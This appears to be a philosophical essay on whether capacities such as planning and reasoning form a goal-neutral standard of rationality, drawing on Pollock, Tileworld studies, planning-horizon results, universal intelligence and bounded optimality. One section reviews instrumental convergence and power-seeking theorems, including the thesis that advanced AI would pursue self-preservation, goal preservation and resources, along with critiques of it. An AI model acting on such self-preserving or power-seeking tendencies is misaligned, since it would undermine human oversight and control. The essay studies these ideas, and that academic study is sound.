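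If the robots reason with probabilities, they need to consider the consequences of a mistake only when they decide what to do, so both can form beliefs in the same way. It is harder to separate those consequences from belief in an agent that either believes something or doesn't. According to Verheij, Pollock's rule for reasoning from statistics treats any probability above 0.5 as a prima facie reason for belief. The probability that the pump is fine is 0.7, so both robots would have a reason to believe it. The laboratory robot could safely act on this belief, but the hospital robot should do so only if the probability is above 0.9. The designers would have to give the hospital robot a stricter standard for that belief, or make it keep track of how strong its reasons are.

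Pollock could suggest a single design for both robots, in which the threshold depends on how much the robot dislikes each kind of mistake. This would work, but the designers would still have to give the two robots different dislikes. If an agent's dispositions to like and dislike things are part of its architecture, the robots would have different architectures, each better at its own job.

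## Long-range planning

Each of the two pump robots had one decision to make. An agent with a more distant goal usually has several, and the right choice in one often depends on the others. For a robot delivering a parcel to a locked room on the third floor, fetching the key first makes sense only if it then goes upstairs and uses it.

Planning means choosing a structured course of action based on its expected results. *Ends and Means in Planning* describes a course of action as a sequence of acts related to each other as means, and distinguishes planning from "opportunistic decision-making", which lacks this structure. So an agent that works out the likely results of each act separately and picks the best act each time isn't planning. Habit is even further from planning, because an agent acting from habit does what has worked before without considering the results. Someone who always drives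 home by the ring road is following a habit. Someone who takes whichever road looks clearest at each junction is choosing one act at a time, and someone who works out a route that passes the chemist before it closes has a plan.

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock writes that the essence of a rational agent is its ability to make and carry out plans. But making plans is already part of the doxastic-conative loop, so every agent in his argument plans to some extent. His claim is interesting only if it is about long-range planning.

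### Choosing plans instead of acts

Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the available act with the highest expected value. In *Against Optimality* (2006), Pollock argues that this rule goes wrong when acts work together. His example is a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Suppose each delivery is worth $100, a trip costs $10, and overloading the truck has a one-in-five chance of doing $300 of damage to the springs. Taking both loads at once is worth $200 − $10 − $60 = $130 on average, and taking only the gold or only the silver is worth $90. A driver who picks the best of these three acts will overload the truck, although two separate trips would be worth $180.

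One act can also interfere with another. A delivery vehicle with a low battery might do best to recharge before delivering a package. But if it will recharge at a cheaper station across town, where it has other work all afternoon, it may do better to deliver the package first.

A defender of classical decision theory could reply that the value of taking only the gold should include what the driver will do next. If she is going to come back for the silver, taking the gold is the first of two trips worth $180 together, and the theory gives the right answer. Pollock partly anticipates this reply when he suggests that an act may have no definite expected value apart from its context. A defender who replies this way also concedes most of Pollock's point. The driver can count the second trip only if she has decided to make it or can predict that she will, and either way she has to think beyond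 the next act.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock thinks that agents usually can't choose between plans by adopting the one with the highest expected value, because no such plan exists. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, and delivering it to office 2 is worth 9. Recharging the battery is worth 5, so delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 14, more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but adding another useful errand to the office 2 plan could beat that too, so a robot that refused to adopt any plan with a better competitor might never adopt one.

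If each plan covered the rest of the robot's existence, there would be no errands left to add. Pollock calls these universal plans and grants that comparing them by expected value initially seems plausible. But they become unmanageably large, as full probability distributions do, because the agent would have to prepare for every possible combination of features in its situation. Even this argument depends on what the agent is for, since Pollock allows that a simple mail-delivery robot might be able to construct a universal plan, though a planetary explorer could not.

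Pollock's alternative is locally global planning, which he also presented at a workshop in 2000, in *Locally Global Planning*. The agent has a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It is rational to make a change *C* to the master plan *M* if and only if

EV(*M* changed by *C*) > EV(*M*),

where EV is expected value. If the office robot already plans to recharge, adding the delivery to office 1 raises the value of its master plan by 10, and adding the delivery to office 2 raises it by 9. The battery no longer distorts the comparison. A change can also remove plans. A robot truck that discovers a cheaper petrol station should drop its plan to fill up elsewhere, since it can fill its tank only once.

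Pollock's agent provisionally adopts any plan that improves on doing nothing, then replaces it if it finds a better one. This differs from what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or accepting a plan if its value reaches a fixed threshold. A satisficer rejects a plan that falls short of the threshold, even if the only alternative is to do nothing, and keeps a plan that reaches it, even after finding a better one.

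The agent can also plan far ahead without filling in every detail. Someone planning to attend a conference might decide to fly to Los Angeles and rent a car, and work out the rest later. Pollock points out that you can agree to pick up a friend at the airport before the friend has bought a ticket.

Pollock's rule identifies improvements, but it doesn't specify where an agent should look for them or when it should stop. An agent that acted on the first mildly useful plan it thought of would comply with the rule, even if another minute's thought would have produced a much better one. Pollock says the best way to search may depend on the agent's situation and computing power, so there may be no planning algorithm that is best for all agents at all times.

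### When to reconsider

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (Martha Pollack, not John Pollock) argue in a 1988 paper that plans also have a major role in limiting how much further practical reasoning an agent has to do. If you have decided to take the 9.15 train, you can turn down a 9.30 breakfast without weighing it up, and concentrate on getting to the station. This saves time whatever your reason for travelling. But if you never reconsider your plan, you will keep walking to the station even after hearing that the trains are cancelled.

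Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how firmly agents should keep to their plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent moves tiles around a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter can set. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had suggested that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment could be useful.

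Martha Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, describes a larger experiment that replicated and extended this work. The agent now also had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. She and her colleagues tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for a total of 7,854 runs. Each run lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 units of distance.

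More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent did significantly better than the least committed one at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates of change. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world there is usually enough time to think, so thinking less gains little. In a faster world, saving time matters more, but so does missing an opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost everything.

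These results are about how to use plans, not whether to have them. The experiment varied the environment and the agent's commitment to its plans, but not the goal. The agent had several kinds of task, but its success was always measured in points. If one rare kind of hole had been worth more than all the others together, it would have made sense for the agent to abandon its current plan whenever one appeared. Pollack's strategy lets a sufficiently important option override a plan, but a designer has to decide what counts as important, and that depends on the goal.

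### Which goals need a plan

The best reason to think planning is goal-neutral is that the same method can serve very different goals. In goal regression, an agent identifies a condition that would let it achieve its goal, adopts that condition as a new goal, and works backwards until it reaches conditions that already hold. To destroy a radar station, a robot has to get close to it, which requires a route past the guns, which requires finding out where the guns are. A robot sent to photograph or repair the station could work back through much the same steps. Most distant goals, whether constructive or destructive, require several steps that have to fit together.

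An agent can reach some distant goals without looking far ahead. A robot can cross an open field to a radio beacon by always moving in whichever direction makes the signal stronger. It needs to plan further ahead when the best next step seems to lead away from the goal, such as going downstairs to get the key to a room upstairs. How often this happens depends on the obstacles as well as the distance to the goal.

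Other goals need only a single immediate response, as when someone shuts a door on an intruder or, often, when an animal escapes a predator under water. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024), most things a fish can see are already within striking range, and fish have extremely quick escape responses that depend on the Mauthner pathway in the brain. A fish that stopped to compare escape routes would probably be eaten before it chose one.

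Animals on land can see much further and so have more time to think. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to find out when planning would help such an animal. A prey animal had to reach safety, at least 14 moves away across a grid, without being caught by a predator. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Before each move, prey that planned simulated up to 5,000 possible situations, which let them look about six moves ahead. Prey that relied on habit chose from routes that had previously led to safety, favouring those that had worked best, and followed the chosen route to the end wherever the predator went.

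In open surroundings meant to resemble water, seeing further significantly improved the planners' chances when they simulated 1,000 or 5,000 situations, but not when they simulated only 100. Still, habit did about as well as planning at every visual range, because the successful routes were all very similar.

Mugan and MacIver then generated 200 environments, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning did significantly better than habit at the intermediate levels, where open and closed areas formed patches as they do in a savanna. There the prey could hide behind obstacles or mislead the predator, and the best route depended on what the predator did. In sparse or very cluttered environments, the difference was not significant.

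The habits in these simulations were extremely rigid, since the prey ignored the predator once they had set off. A simple rule, such as moving behind the nearest obstacle whenever the predator comes into view, would be a more demanding comparison. Real prey also lack a perfect model of the predator.

The simulations varied the terrain and how far the prey could see, but the goal was always to reach safety alive. If the prey had only needed to stay out of sight for a minute, the best policy might have been to hide behind the nearest bush and keep still, even in the terrain where planning was most useful.

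### How far ahead to look

Long plans depend on long chains of predictions. If each step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a 20-step chain is entirely right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per step, the probability is about 0.82. A chain is more likely than not to contain a mistake once it reaches 14 steps at 0.95 per step, or 69 steps at 0.99.

Prediction errors are less of an obstacle to long-range planning than the calculation implies. Mistakes may occur together, for example because they all follow from one false belief about the battery, in which case the chance of a perfect 20-step prediction could be as high as 0.95. A plan can also succeed despite a mistake. *HaM-World* (2026) notes that a planner that observes the world and replans after every step does not need predictions that are accurate 20 steps ahead.

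Even so, looking further ahead can make an agent's decisions worse as well as slower. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that use data to estimate a model of how their actions affect the world. Such an agent can ignore the distant future by using a discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*. Its effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if γ is 0.99. If the model is exact, a shorter horizon saves computing time at the risk of a worse plan. But Jiang and colleagues prove that if the model is only an estimate, a horizon shorter than the task calls for can produce a better plan.

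An agent that looks further ahead has more plans to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only by luck. For a similar reason, a complicated curve can fit a few measurements perfectly and then predict the next one badly.

Suppose a fruit-picking robot can go to a nearby tree that reliably yields 7 kilos, or to one of ten distant trees that each yield 10 kilos on a good day and nothing on a bad one. One of the distant trees has good days 90% of the time, and the other nine have them 30% of the time. The robot has only its records to go by, so it goes to the tree with the highest average recorded yield, choosing at random if trees tie. If it has visited each distant tree twice, it will often pick a poor one that happened to have two good days, and its next trip will yield about 6.6 kilos on average. A robot too short-sighted to consider the distant trees would get 7.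 After 20 visits to each tree, the far-sighted robot would average almost 9.

The far-sighted robot wrongly treats two visits as conclusive. If it allowed for how little evidence it had, it would have less reason to shorten its horizon, but it would need to calculate more.

Later work suggests that the best horizon depends on how much the agent knows, which can vary from state to state. *POMRL* (2022) compares learners with 5, 10, 20 and 50 samples per task, and finds that the best horizon is longer for learners with more data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that adjusts the horizon to how much error the model accumulates around the agent's current state. In experiments, agents that used this method learned more efficiently than the comparison agents.

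*HaM-World* also reports tests of one planner on four tasks. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on each. When the planner planned 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6, it did better on only one task. On the other three, its score fell by between 8.8% and 85.8%, and planning took more than three times as long.

Better short-term predictions don't necessarily make longer plans worthwhile. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the most accurate single-step predictions was the worst for long-range planning. The comparison covers only one task, and the versions also differed in other ways, so accuracy may not have caused the poor planning.

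Even perfect information about the future can stop being useful beyond a certain point. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (2026) describes a horizon beyond which knowing more about the future doesn't increase the profit from operating a battery. Next month's electricity prices are presumably of little use in scheduling a battery that fills up in a few hours.

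How much an agent loses by being short-sighted also depends on its goal. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) investigates what limits this loss when the agent's model is accurate. Some of the relevant properties depend only on how actions change the world, but others depend only on the reward function, which represents the goal. For example, two robots might have the same map, parcels and small battery, but one earns a point for each parcel it delivers, while the other earns nothing unless it delivers them all. The first may do quite well by planning one delivery at a time, but the second should check that it can finish the whole round before it sets off.

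## Scoring an architecture across all goals at once

Long-range planning, like rich representation and reasoning, helps with some goals more than others. Pollock could accept this and still claim that an architecture with all three does better overall. To test that claim, we need a way of adding up an architecture's successes. The obvious formula is

*S*(*A*) = Σ *w*(*g*, *e*) × *V*(*A*, *g*, *e*).

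Here *V*(*A*, *g*, *e*) is the expected success of architecture *A* when its makers build it for goal *g* and put it in environment *e*. The weight *w*(*g*, *e*) is how much that combination counts, and the weights add up to 1. The earlier averages for the planner, the modeller and the reflex agent came from this formula, with four goals and one environment.

The formula also needs a common scale of success, because changing a goal's scale has the same effect as changing its weight. If we score survival out of 10 and door-guarding out of 100, door-guarding counts for ten times as much as it would if both were scored out of 10.

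If any weights are neutral, equal ones seem the best candidates, because they don't favour any goal or environment. But with equal weights, every architecture can get the same score.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. A search algorithm here is a rule for deciding where to look next, given what it has found so far, and a problem assigns a value to every place the algorithm could look. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many places and values. They count only how many new places the algorithm looks in, not its computing time.

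For example, if a house has three rooms, each either warm or cold, there are eight possible houses. A robot's goal is to find a warm room, and it has time to look in two. One robot looks in the kitchen and then the bedroom. Another looks in the kitchen, then in the bedroom if the kitchen was warm or the study if it was cold. Each finds a warm room in six of the eight houses. No other rule would do better, because any room the robot hasn't looked in is warm in exactly half the houses that match what it has seen so far.

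One surprising consequence is that a rule that always heads downhill does as well on average at finding the highest point in a landscape as one that always heads uphill. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than it on the rest. No algorithm dominates another, since one that did at least as well on every problem and better on some would have a higher average.

In real houses, warm rooms tend to be next to other warm rooms, so a robot that has found one has a reason to look next door. Giving all eight houses equal weight amounts to assuming that knowing whether one room is warm doesn't help you predict the others. Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody faces a set of equally weighted problems, but they warn that the existence of a pattern doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The designer has to know what the pattern is, because a rule that works when warm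 rooms cluster will fail when they alternate. The theorem also holds for some unequal weights. If each room is warm with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all the rules still tie.

In this theorem, a place's value depends on both what it is like and what the searcher wants. Averaging over all problems therefore averages over both worlds and goals. Pollock wants neutrality between goals, so it matters whether the algorithms tie because of the averaging over worlds or the averaging over goals.

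### Two buttons and two lamps

Imagine an agent that can press one of two buttons, once. The left button lights a red lamp and the right button lights a green one. The agent's design goal is equally likely to be red light or green light, and it scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it.

An agent that always presses the left button scores +1 if the goal is red and −1 if it is green, so it averages 0 when the goals have equal weights. An agent that takes its goal as an input and knows which button does what scores +1 either way, so equal weights don't make the agents tie. The second agent also dominates the first, since it does as well when the goal is red and better when it is green.

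Now let the wiring vary too. Half the time someone has swapped the wires, and the agent can't tell. There are four equally likely cases:

| Agent | Red goal, normal wiring | Red goal, swapped | Green goal, normal wiring | Green goal, swapped | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always presses left | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Takes goal as input, assumes normal wiring | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

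No other rule does better. If the agent could try a button before its score counted, it would learn the wiring and score +1 every time. But if someone reshuffled the wires after every press, trying a button would be useless, and all agents would again average 0. So weighting all goals equally does not necessarily erase the differences between architectures, unless the equal weights also cover worlds that no agent can learn about.

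This helps Pollock's case, but the informed agent has an advantage only if the goal may change after the engineers have finished, much as an agent needs a world model only if its work is varied enough. Engineers who knew that the goal was green could build an agent that always presses right, which would score +1 without knowing anything. If "always left" and "always right" count as two settings of one architecture, that architecture also averages +1.

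The weights on goals also matter again if learning the goal lowers the agent's score. Suppose it lowers the informed agent's score by *c*, and the goal is red with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5. The informed agent then averages 1 − *c*, and the agent that always presses left averages 2*p* − 1. Learning the goal is worthwhile only if *c* < 2(1 − *p*). This means *c* must be below 1 if red and green are equally likely, but below 0.1 if the goal is red 95% of the time.

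### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score that covers an infinite range of environments without making all agents equal. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment *μ* whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and is at most 1. The formula has no separate term for goals, because the environment supplies the rewards and the agent always tries to get as much reward as it can. Two rooms that differ only in whether they reward red or green light count as two environments.

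*K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter couldn't have used equal weights, since there are infinitely many environments. They reply to critics that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because their weights are unequal.

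The measure seems to rank some simple agents as Pollock would expect. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb the slide for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead has no reason to climb. Legg and Hutter argue that looking two turns ahead leads to a higher score in general, but they don't prove it. Some caution is reasonable because their agent has to estimate future rewards from experience, and Jiang and colleagues showed that looking further ahead can make an agent do worse when it relies on estimates.

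Legg and Hutter defend the simplicity weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If you see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, you expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should reward agents for preferring the simpler hypothesis.

That may be a good reason to expect the world to be simple, but it is no reason to care more about simple goals. The formula favours simple goals as well as simple worlds, because goals are part of environments in this framework. A program that rewards an agent for pressing the same button every time is far shorter than one that rewards it for looking after a child, so button-pressing has far more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence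 with good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

Legg and Hutter also ignore how an agent works. They accept that a gigantic look-up table of answers would be intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, and they deliberately leave memory and computing time out of the definition. This view of intelligence is coherent, but it is not much use to an engineer choosing between architectures, because computing time can decide which one does better. The planner lost at guarding the door because thinking takes time. The score also cannot be calculated exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and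 Veness (2011) offer a way to approximate it and note that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

### Who chooses the reference machine?

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For any two machines, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, since each machine can simulate the other. Legg and Hutter take some comfort from this, but they admit that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

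A 10-bit difference in description length between two machines is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe on the first machine and 15 on the second, while another takes 15 on the first and 5 on the second. An agent that succeeds only in the first environment scores 1/32 on the first machine and 1/32,768 on the second. An agent that succeeds only in the second environment gets the same scores in reverse, so each agent outscores the other by a factor of 1,024 on one machine.

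Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which every possible way of behaving has the same score. Their method resembles the random wiring of the two buttons. Alongside each environment, the machine includes versions that swap the agent's actions in every possible pattern, all with equal weight, so what the agent does has no effect on its score.

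Someone choosing the reference machine can also rig the measure against a particular agent. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine but is too demanding for any real computer to run. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment in which that action leads to no reward ever again, while every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If a new machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as you like on some reference machine.

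Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and it is fair to object that nobody would choose them. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and these results don't show that they were wrong. But there is no accepted way yet to tell which machines are natural. Even if we required a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, someone would have to choose the standard.

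The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an agent only has to predict a sequence, a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. A bad starting assumption does limited harm because the agent keeps seeing what really happens. But an agent that has to act may never discover that its assumption is wrong. For example, if it starts out convinced that leaving the house leads to disaster, it will stay inside.

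Leike and Hutter also show that no policy dominates any other across all the environments in the formula. Given any two policies, they can construct an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where the two diverge. So a standard that relied on dominance across all these environments to be neutral couldn't rank any agents. The informed agent could dominate the one that always pressed left only because the example allowed just one kind of wiring.

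Pollock doesn't have to be neutral between worlds, though. Engineers have evidence about the world their agent will work in, and using that evidence doesn't favour anybody's goal. If the wires are never swapped, it would be silly to rank agents as if they were. Weights on goals are harder to justify this way, because no observation could show that guarding a door matters half as much as survival. A manufacturer could find out how often customers order door guards, but it would learn what customers want, not which architecture is better from a neutral point of view.

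### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the problem by not claiming to be neutral. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they consider which program is best for a particular machine, *M*, in a particular class of environments, *E*, by a particular measure of success, *U*. The bounded-optimal program is

*ℓ** = argmax *V*(*ℓ*, *M*, *E*, *U*),

where *ℓ* ranges over all the programs that *M* can run, *V* is the expected success of a program, and argmax picks out the program for which *V* is highest.

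Because the program has to run on *M*, time spent thinking counts against it. If the processor is slow and *U* measures only whether the door stays shut, the best program is probably something like the reflex agent. On a much faster processor, a planner might do just as well. If *U* measured survival in the wild instead, the planner might do much better. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which lets a program make up for being slower than its rivals by running on a machine faster by some constant factor. The exact speed of the machine therefore matters less, but they don't relax the dependence on *U* in the same way.

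Pollock could take *U* to be an average over many design goals. Bounded optimality would then precisely define "the best architecture" for that average, accounting for the time and computation that thinking takes, but he would still have to specify the average.

### Means that serve most goals

The weights would matter much less if some things were useful for nearly every goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain means increase an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, acquiring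 resources and cognitive enhancement.

Cognitive enhancement is close to what Pollock has in mind. It seems that an agent with almost any goal would do better with more accurate beliefs and better plans. But Bostrom's "wide range" and Pollock's "many" do not necessarily mean "most".

Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's statement claims both that the means would help with many goals and that agents will probably pursue them. Pollock needs only the first claim. A better memory could be useful to a robot that never tried to improve its memory.

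Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). For example, a robot might stand at a fork in a corridor, with a single room on the left and a hall with three rooms on the right. It will choose one room and stay there. If each room has a random value to the robot, drawn independently from the same range, the most valuable room is on the right three times out of four. A robot that chooses optimally will therefore turn right for three-quarters of its possible goals.

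*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) summarises the general theorem, which covers cases in which the possible futures after one action include a copy of the futures after another. In these cases, for most distributions of goals, the action that leaves more options open is more likely to be best. The other action can still be best for a particular goal, as going left is for a robot whose goal concerns only the room on the left.

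Alexander Turner and colleagues measure the power an agent has in a state *s* by how well it could do from there, averaged over goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V**(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* is a randomly chosen reward function (a goal), *γ* is the discount factor, and *V**(*s*, *R*) is the highest total discounted reward an agent starting in *s* could expect. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over goals. If each room's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 3/4 in the hall on the right and 1/2 at the door of the single room on the left.

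This result depends on how we count the options. If a goal could also specify one of three corners of the room on the left, that room would offer as many options as the hall. When we treat the four rooms as interchangeable, we are choosing weights, just as we did when we counted three doors as three goals.

The measure also evaluates situations rather than architectures. *V** is what the best possible agent would achieve, so the formula ranks the hall above the single room but not the planner above the reflex agent. It doesn't capture the benefit of thinking better, because an agent that already acts optimally has nothing to gain from it. We could replace *V** with what a particular architecture would achieve from a given starting point, but that would give us the formula at the beginning of this section, which also needs weights.

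In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that a rational agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choices that leave more choices for later. He does not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as cognitive enhancement.

Random desires can favour certainty. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, while each of the others is a coin toss between two outcomes. If we draw the values of all five outcomes from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if no option were favoured. This is because the value of a coin toss is the average of two outcomes, which is less likely to be very high than the value of a single outcome. The bias is small and depends on drawing desires in this way.

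The lack of a bias towards cognitive enhancement is a bigger problem for Pollock, though it may not defeat his view. An agent with completely random desires might dislike being clever or want something that needs no cleverness. Pollock could reply that few of the goals people design agents for are like that. But he would then be relying on a judgement about which goals are realistic rather than a fact about all goals.

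More recent critics have mainly attacked the conclusions that others draw about dangerous AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that power, as Alexander Turner and colleagues define it, is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and that it isn't surprising if agents seek that. It doesn't follow that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The objection doesn't affect Pollock's argument, which doesn't depend on that conclusion. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* maintains that we can't predict what an AI will do from the space of possible plans alone, because we also need a view on how it selects plans. Similarly, if weights are supposed to reflect the goals that agents will really have, we need to know how those agents come about.

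*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Suppose someone gives up her ambition to become a pianist. According to the argument, she does not fail to take the means to a goal she has, because she no longer has it. A defender of goal preservation could answer that if she takes a pill to remove the ambition, she still has it when she swallows the pill. Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list but not on Pollock's, so the dispute would bear on Pollock's argument only if someone proposed that a good architecture must also hold on to its goals.

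### Choosing weights in practice

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) recommends several criteria for comparing architectures. An architecture is general if it supports intelligent behaviour in many environments, versatile if engineers can adapt it to each one without much effort, and taskable if it can carry out many tasks on command. Other criteria include rationality, efficiency, and the ability to learn and to operate for a long time without help.

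They also want an architecture to be both reactive, responding quickly to unexpected events, and persistent, continuing to pursue its goals when its surroundings change. They point out that a good agent can be both, since it can deal with an interruption and then return to its task. But improving one may mean giving up some of the other. A robot firefighter and a robot that copies manuscripts would need different compromises, and the list doesn't specify how much each criterion should count.

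Langley and colleagues say they based the criteria on qualities of human behaviour. They also insist that experiments comparing architectures should control for the task and for how much knowledge each system starts with. These controls make a comparison fairer, but the experimenters still have to choose the tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further and calculate a single score. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, including general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, drawing on a psychological theory of human abilities. Each counts for 10% of the score. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

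Here too, the result of using equal weights depends on how we divide up the abilities. The list counts storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate abilities. A system that scores 100% on the other eight but zero on both of these averages 80%, and loses to one that scores 85% on all ten. If we treat storage and retrieval as a single ability and weight the resulting nine equally, the first system averages about 89% and wins. Someone who wanted a research assistant to work on a project for months would probably prefer the system with a memory, while someone who only wanted answers to separate questions might prefer the first.

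## Whether a neutral standard is a standard of rationality

Suppose someone found defensible weights, and rich representation, reasoning and long-range planning turned out to help with most of the goals anyone would build an agent for. Pollock would still need an argument for his last step, from a neutral perspective on architectures to a generic concept of rationality, because a feature can be useful without having anything to do with rationality.

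His argument applies just as well to other features. For many design goals, an agent in a complex and uncooperative environment will probably work better with a faster processor, a larger memory, more energy and thicker armour, which is at least as plausible as the claim about planning. But people aren't irrational for being slow or forgetful, or for bruising easily. Someone who takes five minutes to work out a tip hasn't reasoned any worse than someone who takes five seconds, provided they both get it right.

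Armour and energy are easy to set aside, because they aren't part of cognition. Speed and memory are harder to exclude, since an architecture with too little of either may be unable to reason or plan at all. Pollock therefore needs a way to tell which useful features of an architecture bear on rationality.

### What an agent can monitor

Pollock does have a condition of this kind. He suggests that rationality covers only the processes we can monitor. He points out that a person who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk, but isn't irrational for seeing them. We experience the results of vision but not the steps that lead to them, whereas we can follow the steps of our reasoning and often notice when one goes wrong. If we can't monitor a process, Pollock sees no point in saying that it has norms, as opposed to general principles that describe how it works.

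Pollock thinks of monitoring as something like a golfer's ability to tell that he has mishit the ball because the swing felt wrong, even if he couldn't describe a good swing. Monitoring can't mean looking up a rule before each inference, because you would first need a justified belief that the rule applied to the case, which would require another rule, and so on without end.

*The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* applies the condition to quick and inflexible modules, which produce beliefs without revealing how. Standards of rationality apply to what the agent does with a module's output, but not to how the module works. On this view, someone who flinches when a ball flies out of the screen in a 3D film isn't irrational, but they probably are if they think it over and still believe that the ball was real.

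The condition seems to exclude speed and memory, since you can't monitor how fast your nerve cells fire and correct them. But it also excludes much of Pollock's list, because the list consists of capacities, and agents monitor how they use their capacities. A fox can't notice and correct its inability to plan for next year, so lacking long-range planning doesn't make it irrational. A tenant who can plan, knows the rent is due on Friday and spends the money on Thursday is a better candidate for irrationality. People can also monitor some uses of time and memory. You can notice that you have spent twenty minutes choosing a sandwich, or write down a phone number because you know you will forget it. So the condition fits a standard for using the abilities one has, while Pollock's argument was about which abilities are worth having.

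It is also unclear whether the limit comes from the design problem or only from human beings. Which processes people can monitor depends on how their brains happen to work. An engineer could let a robot inspect every stage of its own vision. If the robot could discover that it was mistaking shadows for holes, and correct this, its vision would meet Pollock's condition. Such a robot might well be irrational if it saw pink elephants and didn't check its vision.

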